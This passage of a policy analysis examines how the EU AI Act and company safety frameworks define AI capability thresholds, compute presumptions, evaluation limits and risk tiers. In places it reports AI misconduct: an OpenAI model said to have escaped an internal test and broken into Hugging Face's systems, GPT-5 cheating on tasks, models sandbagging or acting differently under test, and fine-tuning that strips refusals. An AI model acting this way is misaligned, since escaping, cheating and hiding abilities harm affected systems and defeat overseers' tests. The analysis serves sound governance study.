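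A capability test would put the duty on the company that knows the software best. It would also cover almost every maker of a photo app, since software that groups family pictures well can usually find a face in a crowd. Legislators would then need another way to exempt harmless apps.

### Critics on both sides, and a later start

The European Parliament supported a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance in June 2023. That December, after three days of negotiation with EU governments, it accepted a ban with exceptions. Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* also reports that business groups complained about heavy compliance burdens.

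Opponents of surveillance have some reason to worry about enforcement. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after the Commission issued its February 2025 guidelines, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the bans. The ban on real-time identification leaves sales legal, so it depends heavily on authorities checking how the police use the systems they buy.

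Businesses have had more success. Regulation 2026/1744, the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, became law in July 2026. The European Union conceded in the regulation that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for systems in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The proposed changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation.

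The postponement also makes an older exemption more valuable to providers. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. If a provider sells one unit of a face-search system in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include the police, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

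Providers also lack settled guidance. The Commission was due to publish its classification guidelines by February 2026, but the draft came out in May, more than three months late. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the guidelines have no formal timetable for adoption and that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation closed on 23 June, and Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expected a final version before the rules apply in December 2027. In September 2026, the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to the guidelines as a draft.

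### A ban that considers capability

The same regulation added a ban that does not depend only on a system's stated purpose. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell an AI system in the EU that is intended to produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This part of the ban is an ordinary purpose test, and it covers "nudification" apps that advertise what they do. On its own, it would miss a general image generator that produces the same pictures when a user asks.

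Legislators therefore added a second test, which considers a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities". If these make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, the provider may sell the system only with reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union lists refusal training, output filters and cleaning the training data as possible safeguards. The preamble adds that companies may still develop the underlying technical ability, so the duty depends on what users can get from the finished system.

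Annex III has no equivalent for a photo app whose software could search a crowd. Legislators may have made this distinction because a forbidden image is harmful whoever makes it, while face matching is harmless or useful in many settings. A capability test for face matching would also affect far more products.

To prove that a system breaks the new ban, an investigator must also show that the output is obtainable "without requiring significant technical modification". Output obtained through clever prompts should therefore count as evidence, but output obtained by rebuilding the model should not. It is less clear whether a short round of further training, which can make a model stop refusing requests, would count as a significant modification.

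## The EU's general-purpose AI rules: defined by capability, measured by computing power

The provider of a face scanner can tell a regulator what the scanner is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to declare. A test of intended purpose would therefore have left legislators with two poor options. They could class every such model as high-risk because some customer might use it to screen job applicants, a use listed in Annex III, or class none as high-risk because no provider had named that use.

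The 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. Member states added rules on general-purpose AI to their negotiating position in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on a separate chapter in December 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The chapter's definitions refer to capabilities, but most cases depend on thresholds for computing power.

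### Two classes of model

| | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Significant generality, and competence at a wide range of tasks | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models |
| Training compute | More than 10²³ FLOP | More than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Force of the number | An indication, in non-binding guidelines | A presumption, in the Act itself |
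| Main duties | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data | The same, plus model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

For the lower class, the European Commission considered listing the tasks that a model must be able to perform but decided that no precise list was feasible. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) instead use training compute, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. The compute threshold, 10²³ FLOP, is the amount typically used to train a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

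Capability can override the computing-power threshold in exceptional cases. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold counts as general-purpose.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This limit matters for open releases such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

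### A presumption that works in one direction

The Act's legal test for the upper class is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Article 51 calls for evaluating these capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but names none. It presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

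*Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability as of the Act's entry into force, and notes that people may understand a model's full abilities only after its release. It also says that the Commission should adjust the compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with benchmarks.

The Act does not presume that a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in the upper class. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP equals the best models, it still meets the legal definition, and its provider should in principle have all the duties of that class. But under the guidelines, only the compute figures oblige a provider to notify the Commission until it adopts other benchmarks, so the Commission would have to find such a model itself. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP,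 but that figure is ten times the EU's threshold, so the disclosure doesn't show whether any of them fell below it.

### Working out the number

For a large language model that uses all its parameters on every token, the guidelines give a simple estimate of training compute:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the training software works out how to correct the parameters. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

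6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is nearly four times the threshold. Training would cross the line after about 4.1 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through. By the same formula, each of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. Both the filtered and the unfiltered model are below even the lower line, so the chapter would not normally apply to either.

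A company can also estimate its computing use from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 200,000 chip-hours at half the peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second come to about 10²³ FLOP. With either method, the estimate only has to be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so a company that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may really have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

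Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. Providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training a separate model that scores answers.

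It also need not count the computing power used to train a larger model that the new one learns to imitate, a technique called distillation. This exclusion weakens the link between measured computing power and what a model can do. Suppose a company buys access to a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, then uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller one to copy its answers. The smaller model may stay below the threshold even if it can do most of what the larger one can. If one company makes both models, it is less clear whether the smaller one stays below, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model and cites distillation as a reason why models are hard to tell apart.

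Recital 111 refers only to work done before deployment, so the total also leaves out the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. Using more computation per answer, or giving the model better tools, can make it more capable without adding to this total.

### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well before a large training run, so under the guidelines they should estimate how much they will use before the run begins. The notice can therefore arrive before there is a model to test, which would be impossible if the trigger were a test result.

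With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, which should include actual or forecast benchmark results. The guidelines also strongly advise it to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, such as the model's design, training data and tools. The extra duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end at that point, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

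A provider can't keep a model out of the upper class by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to manage. Under the new ban on sexual images, by contrast, adequate safeguards can make it lawful to sell an image generator.

Filtered training data is a less obvious case, because the guidelines list data curation among the facts that may bear on capability. But removing one dangerous subject would rarely change a model's class, since the comparison with the most advanced models seems to concern overall ability. Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro, trained with and without material on cyberattacks, would almost certainly fall into the same class, so the Act's capability test would not capture the difference Moonshot deliberately created.

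The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output (Prighter, *Annex XIII*), as well as benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

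Designation therefore depends on a model's reach as well as its capability. A model of middling ability could qualify because many businesses depend on it and a fault in it could spread to all of them. The Commission's research service has published an outside study on reach, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

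### When somebody else modifies the model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. The Commission considers them providers of a new model only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicator, and sets the threshold for the further training at a third of the compute used to train the original model.

For the model with 405 billion parameters, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to further training on 5.2 trillion tokens. That is more than the 10²⁵ FLOP that would put an entirely new model in the systemic-risk class. If the second company cannot learn or estimate the original figure, the threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two companies could make the same change to the same model and have different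 duties because only one knew how much compute the original had taken.

Setting the threshold relative to the original model's compute makes some sense, because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. But the threshold measures the effort of a modification far better than its danger. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

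The original provider seems to remain responsible for smaller changes. The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risks, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A company that publishes its model's weights would therefore have to assess what strangers could do with a modest amount of further training.

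### A standard that moves with the best models

Unlike most capability thresholds, the definition of high-impact capabilities does not specify a task, and the guidelines say it does not refer to a fixed level. The guidelines do not say how many models count as the most advanced, or whether a model qualifies if it matches the best models at programming but is worse than they are at biology.

A relative standard can also exclude a dangerous model because others have overtaken it. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in the government tests, but the testers still judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company systems. If its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Moonshot could argue that K3 does not match the most advanced models. If the Commission agreed, K3 would pose no systemic risk in the legal sense, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

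The same vagueness gives companies influence over the standard. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" and "compliance" mean. For example, providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

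Supporters of the moving standard can reply that a fixed list of tasks would have become outdated. Negotiators in 2023 would have had to guess which abilities would matter in 2026, and any amendment would have required more negotiation. People have also had the least time to understand the newest models, so it makes sense to concentrate testing on them. And the compute threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it. An older model above the threshold remains in the upper tier until its provider persuades the Commission that it is an exception, and the Commission considers how far above the threshold the model is.

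This is a good defence of the standard as a way to choose which companies to supervise. It is weaker for models like K3, which may be dangerous without being the most capable. The definition also does not help decide how much capability is too much. The EU relies on a second document for that.

### Risk tiers that companies write themselves

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

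Signatories to that chapter must write a safety and security framework. For each systemic risk they identify, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, they set measurable risk tiers based mainly on what the model can do. They may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories then state when they would consider the risk acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and they may not go ahead with a model whose risk they find unacceptable.

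This layer can supply the fixed thresholds that the Act lacks. If a company sets a tier at "can help a novice make a biological weapon", that threshold stays the same as other models improve. But each company sets its own tiers and runs most of the tests itself, so two signatories may reach different conclusions about equally capable models.

The Code also requires a company to assign responsibility for each part of this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This division of responsibility might matter a good deal when a test result threatens a profitable release.

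By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. The guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for measures taken under it.

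### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

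The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. The two classes already affect how the Office treats companies.

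In September, a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

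The Act's consolidated text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP after the July 2026 amendments. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. The list doesn't show which providers have successfully argued that their models don't belong on it. Unless outsiders know how the Commission handles those arguments, they can't tell whether the capability test ever changes the classification suggested by the compute figure.

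In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident raised the question of whether the Act covers models that have not been released. Huxiu's article points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On that reading, the chapter's duties do not apply to an unreleased model, regardless of its capability or the computing power used to train it.

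The guidelines narrow this gap. Under them, a model's life begins with its large training run, and providers should assess risks from then on. A model also counts as being on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product it supplies to others. These rules should cover a model that a company is preparing to release, but one kept purely for the company's own research still seems to fall outside them.

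Even for released models, the Commission relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

Compute is probably easier to check than capability, because a large training run leaves records of chips, hours and electricity. To check a test result, the Office would have to repeat the test with enough elicitation to trust a low score. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office has since asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of these models (European Commission, *Call for participants*), and Martino Lena reports that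 Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

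## Company safety frameworks: capability tiers in use

Some developers set their own capability tiers well before the EU's Code of Practice called for them. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable unless reduced (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Each company chose its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed one.

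### Three sets of tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical, which apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework, last updated in April 2025, "the foundation" of its approach.

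Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, has four thresholds: helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, helping them make new ones, being in a position to sabotage important work, and automating research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has "critical capability levels" for severe risks and lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. The table gives one threshold from each company.

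| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical: building "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended real systems without human help, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Anthropic | Biology and chemistry: significantly helping people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters on requests and answers, vetting of users exempt from the filters, rewards for finding weaknesses, security for the weights |
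| Google DeepMind | AI research: able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at similar cost | Internal approval of a safety case before release or risky internal use, and very strong security for the weights |

A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

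Anthropic and Google DeepMind define their thresholds for AI research partly by results. Google DeepMind's lower research level applies once the company has used a model to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than historical rates. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example of doubling, more computing power and better algorithms normally each bring a threefold gain in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

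A company can look for such a change in its own records, without eliciting a model's best performance. It may notice the change only after the acceleration has begun, although Anthropic also counts a doubling that it expects but has not yet seen.

### From a test to a duty: OpenAI's Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI applied its strictest cyber safeguards to Astra, a then-unreleased model, without establishing that the model needed them. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High for cybersecurity. Several days of internal tests on Astra then showed large advances in hacking and in writing software with little supervision. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, based on the tests and expert assessments, that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. It gave no scores, so outsiders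 cannot judge how close Astra was to the threshold.

OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the new requirements. The company also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training, so that security staff could interrupt dangerous activity. Government agencies and outside safety organisations were also to test the model.

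OpenAI would have found it hard to prove whether Astra had reached the Critical level. To confirm it, OpenAI would have needed good evidence that Astra could break into many well-defended real systems. To rule it out, the company would have had to be confident that no better prompt or tool would change the result. While the question remained open, a thief could have stolen the weights, which OpenAI was protecting only to the lower standard.

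When Anthropic first applied its third safety level, ASL-3, in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* already contained a similar precaution. The policy allowed the weaker safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model in the uncertain zone needed the stronger ones. OpenAI took the same approach to biology that summer, strengthening its safeguards as its models approached the High level, before it rated any model High.

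This reverses the burden of proof from Zellmer's case against Facebook, where it fell on the person seeking protection. A legislator could copy the companies' approach by placing duties on any developer that cannot show its model is below a threshold. But such a rule covers more models as tests get worse at ruling out an ability, and if no test can rule it out, every new model falls into the upper tier.

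In its policy updates, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That duty depends on comparing a new model with an older one, which is much easier than determining whether AI can do a researcher's job.

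Outside reviewers have also found it hard to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a separate assessment of Anthropic's research, METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR claimed in that assessment that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If METR measured progress as Anthropic's policy does, that would put the company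 at about its own threshold.

### Measuring a model in human hours

The best-known measure of how much a model can do on its own is METR's time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers explain that they estimate how long a human expert needs for each task and then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. If *t* is the human time and *h* the model's horizon, the curve has roughly this form:

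*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length *t* equals the horizon *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, because 1 / (1 + 2/8) = 0.8. A legal threshold of this kind would have to state how reliably a model must do the task, since in this example requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon from eight hours to two.

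Equal multiples on this scale can represent different gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

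The human times are uncertain too, because people work at different speeds and sometimes nobody finishes a task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), estimates how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift each model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On METR's original chart, horizons doubled every four months, so a factor of 2.3 amounts to log₂(2.3) ≈ 1.2 doublings, or nearly five months of progress. The chart is therefore good evidence that models are improving quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether a particular model has crossed a fixed capability threshold.

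In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored them judged none of them useful. In another, models marked philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

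Models are improving at this kind of work as well. A year ago, METR described their performance at designing tests as "clearly below the bar". It now describes newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Developers can train a model on millions of coding or mathematics problems because software checks the answers. Nobody can automatically check whether a new research direction is good, so this kind of work is harder to train for and to score.

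Calibrating long tasks also takes a lot of specialist time. If two specialists each attempt fifty 32-hour tasks, they need 3,200 hours in total before anyone has tested a model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) was already suggesting in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks benchmarks badly overstate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about twenty months of progress.

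Benchmark scores are probably a better guide to some capability thresholds than to others. An exploit either works or fails, so hacking resembles the easily checked tasks that models do best, and benchmark scores may be a fair guide to hacking ability. Running a research project involves much more work that nobody can check quickly. A law that used the same kind of test for both would probably put models into the research tier too early.

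### What a low score leaves open

A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a model builds a working exploit in 10% of its attempts. An attacker who lets it try twenty times, and can see which attempt worked, succeeds with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

if the attempts are independent. A tester who allows one attempt would record 10% for the same model. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques of this kind, including taking the best of several attempts and asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and began tracking such gaps systematically.

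Google DeepMind wants its tests to be conservative because outsiders may work much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than the company did when assessing it. The exception is AI research, where the company does not expect anyone else to put in significantly more effort than it does. It sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

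Tools added after a test can change what a model does. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI between April and December 2025 came from programs such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model run commands and work through a long job. It criticizes METR for not testing models inside these programs. If the post is right about the improvement, a developer could move a model into a higher tier by updating the software around it, without further training. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing models with the kinds of tools people are likely to build for them.

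Further training is a particular concern for models that anyone can download. If users train such a model to stop refusing requests, or teach it a subject it lacked, the original test result no longer describes the model they are using.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used another AI to check the model's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reported that this was unlikely, though METR found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. This method depends on the model's reasoning being honest and the company's answers being complete. METR expected the method to need considerable work to keep up with more capable models.

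### Lowering a score on purpose

Moonshot filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on the company's hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If a law set its threshold at 85%, the released version would fall below it, and it would be unclear whether the filtering counted as compliance or evasion.

A rule that attaches duties to a dangerous ability gives developers a reason to remove the ability, which is one of the better arguments for such a rule. The French mask-counting software stayed outside the GDPR's strict rules on biometric data because it never made a face template, and it would be odd to call that evasion. A developer evades the rule if it lowers the model's test score but leaves the ability in place, such as by training the model to fail when it recognises the test, or by removing only the topics the test covers.

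Leaving material out of the training data can cause a real loss of ability, as it did in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. But their filtered model could still answer questions when given the right passage, and an attacker can give K3.1 Pro a hacking manual. A fair test of a filtered model would therefore supply the relevant documents. For a model with public weights, it would also include a modest amount of further training on the missing material. If the model still scores low, the lower tier is justified.

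Moonshot's reduction seems too small to justify a lower tier. The released version of K3.1 Pro fails 19% of the tasks instead of 9.5%, so an attacker would fail twice as often. But the older Kimi K3 scored far lower, and government testers still judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company systems. A tier defined by that ability would presumably include both versions of K3.1 Pro. An 85% score threshold would separate them, even though users could probably do much the same damage with either. This is a good reason to define tiers by tasks that people care about and to treat benchmark scores only as evidence.

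### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, which all three companies helped to found, defends capability thresholds as a compromise. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares them with thresholds based on training compute and on risk. Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, addresses danger most directly, but nobody can yet estimate those quantities reliably for AI. Capability is more closely related to danger than compute is, and easier to measure than risk. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

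Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. American aviation rules, for example, allow a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. With a limit like this, companies have to decide how much harm is acceptable before they know which answer would suit them. It is unclear whether AI companies' capability thresholds keep risk to any particular level.

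Some invented figures show how the two approaches come apart. Suppose that 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%. The expected number of extra successes per year is

50 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 0.2

If safeguards stop 95% of the groups from getting useful help, the figure falls to 0.01. Under a limit of 0.02 a year, the developer could offer the model through a service with these safeguards but could not publish its weights, because people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold alone would not distinguish them.

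But every number in this calculation is a guess. If 200 groups try each year, the guarded service produces 0.04 extra successes and exceeds the limit. A company that wants to release its model has an incentive to choose the lower estimate, and Koessler and colleagues list this incentive among the arguments against risk thresholds. Aviation regulators can check such estimates against long records of flights and failures, but AI regulators have no similar records.

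Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would breach it given certain safeguards, and then base its decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk, because doing so involves weighing harms to some people against benefits to others. This division of labour also seems the most sensible one for a law, since legislators are reasonably good at deciding how much risk the public should bear and testers are better placed to say what a model can do.

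The companies' current frameworks have moved towards basing decisions on risk, but they set no numerical limit for it. When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and releases the model if it finds that risk acceptable. It may consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release adds little danger. A capable open-weight release such as Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore lower the standard Google applies to its own models. Developers could each make a reasonable decision given what the others have done, while the total risk keeps rising.

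### Lines that companies can move

Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, found conditions for halting development in eight of them.

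Anthropic dropped the unconditional version in February 2026. Its policy now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever other companies do from more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic's own plan for such a model consists of security research, logging of its AI development, alignment assessments and outside review, and does not guarantee how safe the model would be.

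Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

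The argument is serious, and it applies to any voluntary limit in a competitive industry. But Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Outsiders most needed to rely on the promise when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. The new policy does give outsiders more information. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and must obtain an outside review if a report both covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk.

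Smaller revisions can also matter. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee trying to steal the weights. Previously, the standard had excluded only state-controlled insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It published the change and recorded it in a changelog, so readers could at least see it.

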